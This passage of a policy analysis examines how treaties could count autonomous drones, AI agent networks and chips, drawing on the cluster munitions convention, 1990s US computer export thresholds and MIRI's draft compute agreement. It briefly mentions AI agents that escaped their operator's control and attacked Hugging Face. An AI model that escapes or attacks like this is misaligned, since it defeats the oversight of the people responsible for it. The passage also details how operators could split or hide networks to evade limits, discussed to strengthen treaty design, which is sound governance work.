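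Whether separate nodes count as one system would matter as soon as a rule set a limit for each system. The December draft would have states restrict the number of engagements a weapon system can undertake autonomously. If a state set that number at ten, 100 single-use drones would comply as separate systems, with one engagement each, but as one system they would reach ten times the limit. The sample clause has the same weakness. A further rule could remove it by counting only the larger system when a smaller one is part of it.

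The UN wording has one advantage over the sample clause, because it assigns autonomy to the whole combination. For example, a system might combine a scout drone that finds vehicles, a ground computer that chooses among them, and 98 attack drones that fly to whatever coordinates they receive. None of these 100 machines identifies, selects and engages targets by itself, but together they do. Under a clause that counts autonomous nodes, the owner could claim that only the computer makes choices and declare one node. But the attack drones should count even though they take orders from another machine, for the same reason that the workers in a team of software agents should.

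*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), by Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drone warfare, defines a swarm as multiple drones that change their behaviour through communication with one another. If one drone finds an air-defence radar, for instance, others might turn towards it while the rest keep searching. Under this definition, a large number of drones that people direct separately is not a swarm, even if they all attack the same town on the same night.

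Kallenborn also considered whether swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. One way to define that category is to require that a weapon be able to kill some minimum number of people. He argued that no fixed number works for a swarm, because drones can be added to it. Suppose the minimum were 1,000 deaths and half the drones in a swarm each killed one person. A swarm of 2,000 drones would qualify and a swarm of 1,900 of the same design would not, even though its owner could buy another 100 at any time.

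One objection is that nobody classes rifles or artillery shells as weapons of mass destruction, however many an army has. The best reply is that ordinary weapons need more people to operate them as their number grows, while drones that coordinate themselves need few. A second objection is that deaths depend heavily on the target. Ten drones over a crowded stadium could kill more people than a thousand over a well-defended base, so a swarm's size is only a rough guide to its danger. A large attack also probably doesn't need communication between drones to be deadly, since a thousand drones acting independently could still exhaust a city's defences.

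These objections count against treating every swarm as a weapon of mass destruction, but they are weak objections to limiting the number of drones. If anything, Kallenborn's argument favours such a limit. Negotiators can agree on how many drones a swarm may contain even if they cannot say how many people it would kill.

### Four tests of connection

Drafters could join nodes into one system by their shared task, their exchange of information, their common command or their physical proximity. The tests disagree about fairly ordinary cases:

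| Case | Shared task | Exchange of information | Common command | Physical proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drones that divide targets by radio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 drones that each search their own area in silence | Yes | No | Yes | Roughly |
| Drones of two allied armies that share sightings | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1,000 agents on one job in several countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
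| 1,000 copies of a chatbot in one building, with unrelated customers | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Physical proximity is the easiest criterion to check but the least useful. It would count the unrelated chatbots as one system and the agents that work together as separate systems. For drones, proximity is some evidence of a common operation, but a single swarm could attack five airfields at once. Norway's convoy example worked because tanks have to be near one another to travel together on a road, whereas machines linked by a network can work together at a distance.

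Defining a system by common command has the advantage that command can be documented. The December draft would have states operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, so a military that followed it should be able to show who controls each drone. But this test would group too many nodes together, because one commander ultimately controls every drone in an army, and one company controls every copy of the chatbot it runs. It would also miss joint operations by allies and any fully decentralised network, and it would be awkward to apply to agents that have escaped their operator's control, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

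A test based on shared tasks would count the team of agents as one system and the chatbots as separate systems, unlike a test based on proximity or common command. But people can describe a task broadly, so that all of an army's drones share the task of defending the country, or narrowly, so that each drone in a swarm has its own task of hitting one tank. The chair of the UN talks faced a similar problem with groups of targets and solved it by relying on what the personnel had determined. A treaty could similarly define a task as whatever follows from one order to a military unit or one instruction to a team of agents. Operators can keep records of these orders and instructions, but they could also split one large order into ten small ones.

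Kallenborn's definition centers on the exchange of information, which comes closest to distinguishing a swarm from a group of separate drones. A treaty would need to refine this criterion in two ways. First, indirect contact must count. Linking every pair of 1,000 nodes directly would take 499,500 links, but an operator can coordinate them all with 999 by using one of them as a hub. Second, the information must affect what the recipients do for the task. Otherwise, drones that broadcast their positions only to avoid collisions would form one system with every aircraft nearby.

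Requiring a minimum speed or frequency of exchange would be risky. INTELLECT-1 was still one model even though its machines went long periods between exchanges, and one of the draft superintelligence agreements already has to deal with this kind of problem in its test for networked chips. The exchange also doesn't have to use radio. Drones could coordinate by watching one another through their cameras, which an inspector monitoring radio signals would not detect.

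Nodes that stay silent until the day of an operation are harder to cover. The treaty could follow the UN's capability test and treat nodes as one system if they *can* exchange information for a task, whether or not they are doing so. Taken literally, that would make almost every computer on the internet part of one system. The treaty could narrow the test to nodes that already have the software to coordinate with one another. For drones in storage, this requirement would replace the shared task, since they have no task yet.

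The remaining case is the thousand drones that search their own areas without communicating. They are autonomous and could overwhelm an air defence, but they do not need coordination software, so a test based on information would treat them as a thousand separate systems. Common command is the better test here, because the treaty could count the drones together if one order launches them. That order comes only at launch, however, so a peacetime limit would have to add up all the autonomous drones that one military unit holds.

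## How earlier limits by number fared

Two earlier limits by number, one set by arms negotiators and one by export regulators, are directly relevant to a count of nodes. The limit in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is based on the number of small explosives inside a weapon, and it has held up, mainly because it works alongside other conditions. American export controls in the 1990s and early 2000s limited the computing power of a single machine, but that limit failed because buyers could link machines that were each under it.

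### The exemption for fewer than ten submunitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. The French F.1 artillery shell held 63 of them, each weighing 244 grams, according to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the treaty. Submunitions endanger everyone where they land, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later.

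The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *draft Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), which its president presented two days before states adopted the treaty, covers any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions of less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that has all of these characteristics:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
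- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The adopted treaty kept the limit of ten, and British law reproduces the treaty's wording in *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010). Riordan explains in *Convention on Cluster Munitions* that the exemption is for advanced weapons, some carrying only two submunitions, that sense and destroy armoured vehicles.

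The number limits how many explosive submunitions each munition can scatter, so an artillery unit could fire 100 shells with nine submunitions each and scatter 900 without any shell reaching ten. The other four conditions are meant to make the individual submunitions safer, which the number does not do.

The minimum weight rules out small bomblets. A shell with nine of the French 244-gram submunitions would meet the limit on number, but its submunitions would be too light. Nine heavy submunitions that exploded wherever they fell could still hit anyone nearby, so the single-target condition requires each one to look for an object such as a tank and attack only that.

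The draft requires submunitions to have a separate electronic mechanism that destroys them if the main fuse fails. That requirement excludes the M-85, which has a mechanical self-destruct device and which Britain and several other states had defended as reliable. Supporters expected about 1% of M-85s to remain unexploded, but a study of those that Israel fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 found a rate about ten times as high, as Borrie recounts.

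Self-deactivation is a backup that stops a submunition from working if it has neither hit a target nor destroyed itself. The draft defines it as the irreversible exhaustion of a part the munition needs, such as a battery. Sweden had argued for electrical systems, saying that batteries always run down, according to a compendium of proposals from the Wellington Conference.

The exemption also begins by stating its purpose. A munition must have the five characteristics "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects" and the dangers of unexploded submunitions. Borrie notes that similar words in an earlier draft could support the argument that a weapon that met every technical condition was still illegal if it caused those effects in practice. The drafters therefore put the number inside a definition based largely on what a weapon does.

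### How the number got into the treaty

Norway and six other states led the negotiations on cluster munitions outside the usual UN forum. The text they circulated for the Vienna conference in December 2007 banned all cluster munitions and left three blank spaces for exceptions, so a state that wanted to keep a weapon had to make a case for it. The Like-minded, a group made up mainly of US allies, proposed most of the exemptions. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, reports that exemptions based on reliability, sensors or a low number of submunitions did not win wide agreement in Vienna.

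Four states proposed numerical limits in writing at Wellington in February 2008. France would have exempted any munition with fewer than "[X]" submunitions, without further conditions. Germany also left the figure blank, but it required each submunition to engage a point target and to have self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms. Britain put the limit in the basic definition, so that a weapon would count as a cluster munition only if it held "more than [x]" submunitions. Japan did the same but gave a figure, "more than 10", and also wanted to exempt any munition that met its tests of reliability or accuracy.

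Three of the four evidently wanted agreement on the principle before they committed to a figure. Critics had good reason to be suspicious of this. Borrie writes that many delegates at the final conference in Dublin knew that most of the proposed criteria were "fronts" for keeping weapons that states already had. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, distinguished between excluding weapons that did not have the effects of cluster munitions and exempting weapons that did.

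Britain tried to save its helicopter rockets, which carried M-73 submunitions, by proposing an exemption for "direct fire" weapons, arguing that the rockets flew on a flat path. Each rocket held nine M-73s, so a limit of ten with no other conditions would have protected them just as well. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Proposal by the United Kingdom for the amendment of Article 2* (2008) shows that Britain proposed its "more than [x]" wording again on the first day in Dublin.

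Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the talks on the definition, asked supporters of each exemption about the harm their weapons caused. He often called on a former British army explosives expert to check the technical claims. Richard Moyes, a negotiator for the Coalition, argued against exemptions based on number, self-destruction or direct fire, because the defining feature of a cluster munition is that it spreads explosive force across an area. By the fourth day MacKay had a text that joined the criteria with "all", so a munition with fewer than ten submunitions was exempt only if each one engaged a point target and had both electronic safety features.

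That text had no weight condition, although Norway had proposed one the day before. The idea came from Ove Dullum, a Norwegian defence scientist who wanted a simpler definition with fewer loopholes. Norway would have exempted submunitions above 20 kilograms, banned those below five, and allowed those in between if they met strict technical conditions. MacKay left the proposal out because delegates had hardly discussed it and some seemed confused about its purpose. Norway circulated an explanation at the start of the second week, and the condition returned. Australia argued for a minimum of three kilograms, and the conference settled on four.

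France had pressed for the upper limit because it wanted to keep its APACHE missile, which attacks runways with heavy submunitions. The suspicion that states chose criteria to fit their stocks therefore applies to a rule the treaty adopted as well as to those it rejected. But the Like-minded also gave up a good deal, since the definition outlawed the M-85, the M-73, and Spanish and Swedish weapons that already had electronic safety features. The conference president described the final text as a package with concessions on all sides, according to a record of the negotiations on the Convention on Cluster Munitions. On 30 May 2008, 107 governments adopted it.

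There seems to be no recorded reason for choosing ten. Japan gave none with its proposal at Wellington. Its definition would have excluded a munition with exactly ten submunitions, which the treaty bans.

For many weapons, the exact limit made no difference. The German SMArt 155 and French-Swedish BONUS shells, which several states wanted to keep, each carry two submunitions. The French F.1 carried 63 and the American M-30 rocket 404. Any cut-off from three to 63 would have divided these weapons the same way. A number is easy to agree on when a wide gap separates what people want to allow from what they want to ban. Networks of AI agents have no such gap, since an operator can run almost any number of agents.

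### Weapons close to the limit

A few weapons do fall near the limit, and they show how much the result depends on what counts as one munition. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon is a bomb that drops ten canisters, each releasing four warheads that search for vehicles. Its manufacturer, Textron, argued that it caused none of the usual humanitarian problems. Borrie explains that the treaty bans it because it has too many submunitions and each weighs less than four kilograms. He also writes that Australia's three-kilogram minimum would have exempted it. Both statements can be true only if they count different things. The whole bomb releases 40 warheads, far above the limit, but a single canister releases four, so a lower weight minimum could have exempted the weapon only if each canister counted as a separate munition.

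Ireland noticed another such gap during the talks. The draft counted submunitions inside a munition, but an aircraft can also drop bomblets from a container that stays attached to it and might not be a munition. During the war in South-East Asia, a B-52 bomber with two Hayes dispensers could release 77,040 small grenades in one run. The negotiators therefore extended the ban to bomblets from dispensers fixed to aircraft. Britain then worried that its helicopters' rocket pods would count as dispensers and the rockets as bomblets, so the drafters limited the term "bomblet" to munitions that are not self-propelled.

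Weapons that manufacturers designed to fit the exemption are harder to find. SMArt 155 and BONUS already existed, and the negotiators fitted the exemption to them. Israel's M999 artillery shell looks more suspicious because it carries nine submunitions, one fewer than the limit. But each submunition bursts into about 1,200 tungsten fragments instead of engaging a single target. Since the shell does not qualify and Israel has not joined the treaty, the number may only reflect how many submunitions fit inside. The M999 would be legal, however, if the treaty had limited only the number of submunitions.

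### Thresholds for exported computers

The US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programmes while letting American companies sell ordinary ones. It needed a measure that covered very different machines, so it used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a computer's design instead of timing the computer on real work.

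The calculation took the number of operations a processor could perform each second and multiplied it by 1/3 + *w*/96, where *w* is the length in bits of the numbers the processor handled. A processor that worked with 64-bit numbers got full credit, and one that worked with 32-bit numbers got two-thirds.

For a computer with several processors, the rules added the first one in full and the others at a discount:

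CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + C₃TP₃ + … + CₙTPₙ

Here CTP is the composite theoretical performance of the whole machine, TP is the performance of one processor, and C is the discount. If the processors did not share memory, C was 0.75 for the second to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th, and 0.30 after that. The rules reduced C further if the links carried less than 20 megabytes per second, so an added processor linked at 10 megabytes per second counted for half as much as one linked at 20.

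This formula was a sophisticated way of counting connected parts. It applied a discount because 100 processors rarely do 100 times the work of one, and slow links waste some of their power. An AI treaty could similarly discount nodes that exchange little information. The formula's weakness was that officials applied it to a machine when a company was about to export it.

From January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to close allies needed no individual licence, while a near-total embargo applied to countries such as Iraq and North Korea. The disputes were mostly about the third tier, which included China, Russia and India. Exporters to those countries needed a licence above a threshold that at first depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian:

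| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The last figure still applied in 2003. In about six years, the threshold for military buyers had risen 95-fold and the distinction between military and civilian buyers had disappeared. The government was mostly following the market, since ordinary business computers kept reaching performance levels that only supercomputers had once reached.

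### The finding on linked machines

The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in December 2000 that these controls were ineffective. They set a performance threshold for individual computers, but a buyer could link many less powerful computers into a cluster that exceeded it. Raising or lowering the threshold would not solve this, because the controls would still measure each computer separately.

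When the threshold was 28,000 MTOPS, a buyer could exceed it by connecting 19 computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS each. Under the government's formula, fast links would give them a combined rating of 2,000 + 18 × 0.75 × 2,000 = 29,000 MTOPS. A single computer with that rating would have needed a licence, but a company could sell the 19 computers unconnected without one, and the buyer could connect them after delivery.

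Slower links would not have helped the regulators much. At ten megabytes per second, the buyer would need 37 machines instead of 19 to pass the threshold. That would cost more but require no special technology or further permission.

Researchers working for NASA had built a cluster called Beowulf in 1994 from 16 ordinary processors and standard network equipment, and other laboratories copied the design. Clusters were better suited to work that divides into fairly independent parts, such as testing many designs at once, than to simulations in which every part constantly needs results from the others. A cluster could therefore be less useful to a weapons programme than a supercomputer with the same MTOPS rating. That is a reason to measure linked machines better, but it does not justify leaving them out.

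The export rules did contain a limited aggregation rule, which added separate parts together before comparing them with a threshold. It covered add-on equipment that a manufacturer had specially designed to combine processors into a more powerful computer. It did not apply to a buyer who used ordinary computers and network cables.

Regulators could have extended the rule in several ways, but each had a difficulty. They could have added up the computers that one customer bought, but customers could have ordered through different dealers or front companies. Controls on network equipment would have affected every office that used it. Restricting the software that coordinated a cluster was even less promising, since much of it was free to download. Inspections after delivery could have shown whether a customer had linked the computers, but officials would have had to visit buyers of very ordinary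 machines, and the buyers could have reconnected them after the visit.

The government kept using thresholds. Within weeks of the report, it tripled the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, which reduced the number of licence applications but did not solve the problem of clusters. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance. This measure counted operations on 64-bit numbers and multiplied them by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. It suited modern hardware better, but it added processors together only if they shared memory or if specially designed hardware joined them, so a cluster of ordinary computers on an ordinary network could still escape the limit.

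### Which case a network of AI nodes resembles

The submunition limit has an advantage over the computer threshold because the manufacturer decides how many submunitions go into a shell, and the shell marks the boundary of the group. An army cannot combine two shells in the field into one with twice as many. Anyone who knows the design knows the count for every shell built to it. With computers, the buyer decided the size of the system after the seller and the government had counted.

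A network of AI nodes is much closer to the computer cluster. An operator can start more agents, connect two teams, or move work to another site after an inspection. The treaty's problem is harder in one respect, because a computer had to cross a border, while an operator can copy a model's weights at almost no cost. Slow connections may also hinder agents less than they hindered the old clusters, since much of what agents exchange is text.

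Inspectors can count drones, but the number that act together depends on software and orders. The exception is a missile or container that carries a fixed number of drones and releases them together. It closely resembles a cluster munition, and a treaty could sensibly limit how many drones each one carries. The treaty would also need to limit how many of these missiles or containers a military unit could hold, because a unit with ten could launch them all at once.

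A treaty can require the operator's own government to keep reporting when nodes join together, a tool that the export controls largely lacked. Export officials made their main decision before a sale and had little access to the buyer afterwards. Ongoing reports would keep the node count current as the system changes, provided inspectors could check them.

Drafters could also improve the sample clause by following the structure of the cluster munitions convention. The sample clause combines a number with other tests, and failing any one of them takes a system outside it. The convention covers nearly every weapon with submunitions but exempts those that meet all five conditions, including a limit on the number of submunitions, so a weapon that fails any condition stays banned. Japan and Britain wanted the number in the basic definition, where a low submunition count alone would have kept a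 weapon outside the ban.

An AI treaty could copy this structure by covering all connected groups of autonomous nodes and exempting small ones that also met safety conditions. Splitting a system into parts, each below the threshold, would then not be enough to escape the treaty. But the definition would be much wider. Few civilians own cluster munitions, while many businesses run teams of agents, and each would have to show that it qualified for the exemption. Drafters would probably need to limit the broad definition to military systems or especially capable models.

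## How a fixed number is avoided or outgrown

Buyers got around the American export limit by linking computers that each fell below it. The operator of a large AI network could get around a threshold of 1,000 nodes by dividing the network into parts that each fell below it, or by replacing its nodes with fewer, stronger ones. Even if the operator did neither, the nodes would probably improve until fewer than 1,000 could do what had once taken thousands.

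### Splitting

The sample clause covers sets of 1,000 or more nodes, so an operator can stay outside it by splitting its nodes into groups of at most 999. An operator with 5,000 nodes needs six groups, because five groups of 999 hold only 4,995. In general, an operator with *N* nodes under a threshold of *T* needs *N*/(*T* − 1) groups, rounded up. A lower threshold makes splitting more work but doesn't prevent it. The same operator needs 11 groups at a threshold of 500 and 51 at a threshold of 100.

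Splitting a system into groups that stop communicating slows the operator's work on any single job. On Ord's estimate of how well agents divide up work, a group of 833 agents would work only 29% to 41% as fast as all 5,000 together, so the limit would have some effect. But an operator with six unrelated jobs loses nothing by splitting. Groups that secretly keep communicating also avoid the slowdown, though the connection test would count them as one system again if someone could show they were in contact. A rule that added up all the nodes under one owner's control would not require such proof.

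Kryś and colleagues describe the same problem in training. They use "compute structuring" to mean dividing one training run into smaller workloads that several cloud companies carry out in parallel, so that no company sees the whole run. The companies already keep some relevant records, since their billing data show how many chip-hours each customer uses (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). But each company has only its own data, and none has data on computers the customer owns.

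Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to issue a warning when a customer reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. A warning at half the threshold would flag all six groups of 833, since each is at 83% of the threshold. The operator could respond by using smaller groups, so warnings help most when the companies share them and somebody adds up the totals.

### Consolidation

An operator can also reduce its node count without reducing the work its system does. Suppose the treaty counts chips. Epoch AI has an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs agents. According to a Russian article on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), NVIDIA's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, and the next model, the VR200, should have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. An operator with 7,200 H200s has seven times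 the permitted number of chips. To run as many agents, it could switch to 900 GB300s, which would put it under the threshold, and later use about 410 VR200s.

These figures are for calculated performance, which real software may not reach. When Epoch AI checked the index against one model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. If the H200 performed as predicted, the GB300's real advantage over it would be closer to fourfold. The operator would then need 1,800 GB300s and would stay over the threshold for one more generation of chips.

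Consolidation is more troubling if the treaty counts agent sessions. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the world's projected supply of AI chips through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model. With the most capable models, agents running nonstop would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent would work 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the estimate is equivalent to between 33 million and 167 million agents.

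Each top-tier agent therefore needs as much hardware as 11 to 57 weaker ones. An operator running 10,000 sessions of the weaker model could use the same chips to run 175 to 880 sessions of a stronger one. Its node count would drop from ten times the threshold to below it, but its agents would be more capable. Anyone who wanted to stay under a session limit would have a reason to make this switch, even though it could make the system more dangerous.

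Drafters can account for chip consolidation by weighting each chip by its capacity, as the MTOPS formula did for processors. Agents have no agreed weighting, so a session limit would probably need a separate condition on the model's capability.

### Growth

The third problem arises without any action by the operator. If the capacity of a node doubles every *d* months, a fixed number of nodes permits 2^(*t*/*d*) times as much capacity after *t* months. For example, if capacity doubles every 12 months, the same number of nodes permits eight times as much after three years.

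Weighting chips by computing power does not fully solve this. Suppose a treaty replaced the limit of 1,000 sessions with a limit on computing power, set at the amount that runs 1,000 sessions today. Each unit of computing power could run 1.77 times as many agents in mid-2026 as a year before (Epoch AI's 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity divided by the 2.6-fold growth in computing power), a doubling time of 14.6 months. If that rate continued, the limit would permit about 5,500 sessions after three years, or between 4,200 and 7,500 using Epoch AI's range of 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold for the growth in agent capacity.

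Other units go out of date faster:

| Unit the treaty counts | What grows | Doubling time | Permitted after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Computing power of the largest data centre | 7 months | 35 times as much |
| TPU chip | Computing power per chip | 11 months | 10 times as much |
| Unit of computing power | Agents it can run | 15 months | 5.5 times as many |

The figure for sites comes from Epoch AI, which has followed the record for the largest data centre since August 2024. The TPU figure is much weaker because it depends on a single quarter. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips than in the quarter before, with twice the total computing power, so the average chip was 21% more powerful. That increase came from customers moving to a newer model, and it may not recur every quarter.

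Lowering the limit automatically by a growth rate written into the treaty would be unreliable, because the rate changes. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as chips sold a year earlier. That is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock, and Epoch AI expects a further slowdown. A schedule based on the unusually large step from the H200 to the GB300 would soon have tightened the limit too much.

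Growth in computing also creates pressure to raise a threshold. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so models that were exceptional when the EU chose the number soon become ordinary. Some researchers have proposed raising it to 10²⁶, which would offset about 20 months of growth at that rate. The Act allows the threshold to be updated but gives no formula for doing so. Export regulators in the 1990s had the same difficulty and kept raising their limit to follow the market. Drafters who fear a particular capability would want to lower the number instead, because each unit of computing achieves more every year. Drafters therefore have to decide whether a threshold is meant to cover dangerous models or exceptionally large ones before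 they adopt a procedure for revising it.

### The covered chip cluster

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt work toward superintelligence, published a draft that tries to deal with all three problems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, or 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Because the unit measures capacity, replacing many weak chips with a few strong ones does not lower the count.

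The draft calls its regulated unit a "covered chip cluster". This is any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in total, if at least one of these conditions joins them:

- The chips are in the same physical location.
- The connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- A network joins them to perform workloads together.

The three conditions in MIRI's draft correspond to the tests of physical proximity, exchange of information and shared task, and meeting any one of them is enough. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second (about 100,000 H100s) *and* had networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of any size therefore fell outside the order if its network was slow enough. Under MIRI's draft, an operator who slows the network still has to avoid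 the other two conditions.

The limit was set at 16 partly because of how long training would take. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the threshold at which the agreement starts to require approval and monitoring. They would need two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it bans training. The bandwidth limit is lower than the speed of links inside AI data centres but higher than that of almost any home or office internet connection, so ordinary people should not break the rule by accident.

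Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility, and they would update a register of the chips every 90 days. The draft also forbids them to break up a cluster in order to escape the definition, but the purpose of a split is harder to establish than a number.

To deal with growth, Article III lets the head of the treaty's technical body immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. This is much faster than renegotiating a treaty, but either country could let a stricter limit lapse by withholding its consent.

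### Forbidding a network and proving that it exists

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced an amendment to the definition of a covered cluster, after a MIRI researcher found that the original left secret training across many small sites more feasible than intended. A set of chips now also counts as a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The three ways of joining the chips did not change.

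The 2025 draft discussed memory but ranked it below speed in importance. But chips with the same speed can differ in memory, and memory limits how large a model a group of chips can hold. Epoch AI reached a similar view of chips that run finished models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares them on memory and the links between chips as well as on speed.

The amendment did not ban anything new in principle. The original text already forbade secret distributed training, because chips that work together over a network counted as one cluster under the third condition, wherever they were. But a violation would have been hard to prove. One small group of chips was legal in itself, and if an inspector found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. The inspector would then have needed evidence about other sites that nobody had found yet.

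The memory limit makes more of these small groups illegal unless their owners declare them. An inspector can work out a group's memory from the chips in the room, without knowing what they are connected to. The amendment therefore lets inspectors rely partly on what they find at one site, instead of entirely on facts about a network, which are hard to prove.

It also means that a secret network would need more sites, and so more people who know about it. Suppose that each of these people has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it. With 100 people, the chance of at least one report is about 10%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The real chances are unknown and would depend on the country, since reporting a secret state programme can be very dangerous. But a rule can be useful even if it only forces evaders to build a larger network, because more people could then report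 it.

MIRI now considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, given whistleblowers, inspections and chip tracking. This is a supporter's judgement, and it relies partly on a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. MIRI had not yet published the full research report when it announced the change.

The sample clause has the same weakness that MIRI found in its own draft. A thousand agents working together from 20 sites count as one system under the clause, but an inspector at one site would see only 50 of them and a network cable.

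### Can any limit on computing last?

Sceptics think repairs like this are futile. They say AI computing is ordinary distributed computing that uses the same machines, networks and methods as weather forecasters and film studios, so a law cannot govern it separately.

Supporters of limits concede much of this. MIRI's draft acknowledges that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. According to Ansari, power consumption alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads from several signals has reached 95% accuracy, but only in cooperative settings. Even at that accuracy, false alarms would outnumber correct detections if training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 large workloads were AI training and the software were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other workloads.

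The volunteer project Folding@home shows that a definition covering every way of joining computers will also cover harmless ones. Kryś and colleagues write that at its peak it combined 280,000 graphics chips to simulate proteins and passed 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is the raw speed of about 1,000 H100s, although the work is too different from AI training for a direct comparison. MIRI's draft counts graphics chips as AI chips, and Folding@home's were networked to perform workloads together. Read literally, the definition would make Folding@home a covered cluster and require governments to move the volunteers' computers into declared facilities, which MIRI surely doesn't intend.

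The most serious concession is that better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on computing. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To provide the same protection, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, which is less than a single chip. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. By the same estimate, the transformer design that most language models use reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) mentions estimates as high as 60-fold a year. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, accepts that limits on computing would likely become infeasible if algorithmic progress continued unchecked, for instance if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

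Supporters first answer that governments can register the chips even if they cannot identify the computing done on them. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the chips go to a small number of places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those two governments could therefore register the chips that provide about four-fifths of it.

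The remaining fifth is a problem because the danger depends on the number of unregistered chips, and a small percentage can be a large number. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter doubles every nine months. If 1% of it always went unregistered, the unregistered amount added each quarter would be 16 times as large after three years.

The second answer in MIRI's draft is to lower the limit, which it suggests may have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, the book of the same name called that figure clearly safe. The draft acknowledges that detection becomes harder as the limit falls. It says that intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, that 1,000 is uncertain, and that groups below 100 are likely to be quite difficult to find. The draft's limit of 16 is already well within that last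 range.

Third, no measure has to work alone. Barnett would start with the memory limit and lower the permitted cluster size if that was not enough. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic, and intelligence agencies could search for secret networks. The MIRI proposals would restrict research into better algorithms to slow the fall in the computing needed. That may be their most controversial element, but the whole scheme depends on it, because without it even a perfect register would eventually have to include home computers.

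A limit on computing could delay the training of leading models for years if governments kept revising it. The sceptics are right that it cannot be set once and left alone. But as Kryś and colleagues point out, training a leading model still takes a very large number of chips, even though the new methods change where those chips can be.

Chip limits are less effective at restricting the use of a finished model, which is what the sample clause mostly concerns. Barnett notes that a model whose training takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips can then run on only a few. The operator in the earlier example ran 64 agents on a server with eight chips, so 16 chips would run 128. If those chips were H100s, they would still be below MIRI's limit on computing power. MIRI's agreement deliberately lets people keep running existing models because it aims to prevent dangerous ones from being trained.

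### How low to set the threshold

A lower threshold makes it harder to split a system to stay below it, but it also covers more operators who do nothing dangerous. Suppose 200 operators worldwide run 1,000 or more nodes, and the number of operators covered doubles each time the threshold halves. Economists find a similar pattern in firm sizes. Suppose also that the treaty's inspectors can make 200 visits a year.

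| Threshold | Groups needed to split 5,000 nodes | Operators covered | Time between visits to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 200 | 1 year |
| 500 | 11 | 400 | 2 years |
| 100 | 51 | 2,000 | 10 years |
| 10 | 556 | 20,000 | 100 years |

The difficulty of splitting and the number of operators rise at nearly the same rate, so no threshold in the table is obviously best. If five of the original 200 operators were dangerous and all the newcomers were harmless, a cut from 1,000 to 100 would add 1,800 harmless operators and make one kind of evasion about nine times as laborious. But unless inspectors knew where to look, they would visit each of the five dangerous operators once every ten years. Lowering the threshold without hiring more inspectors could therefore make the treaty easier to break.

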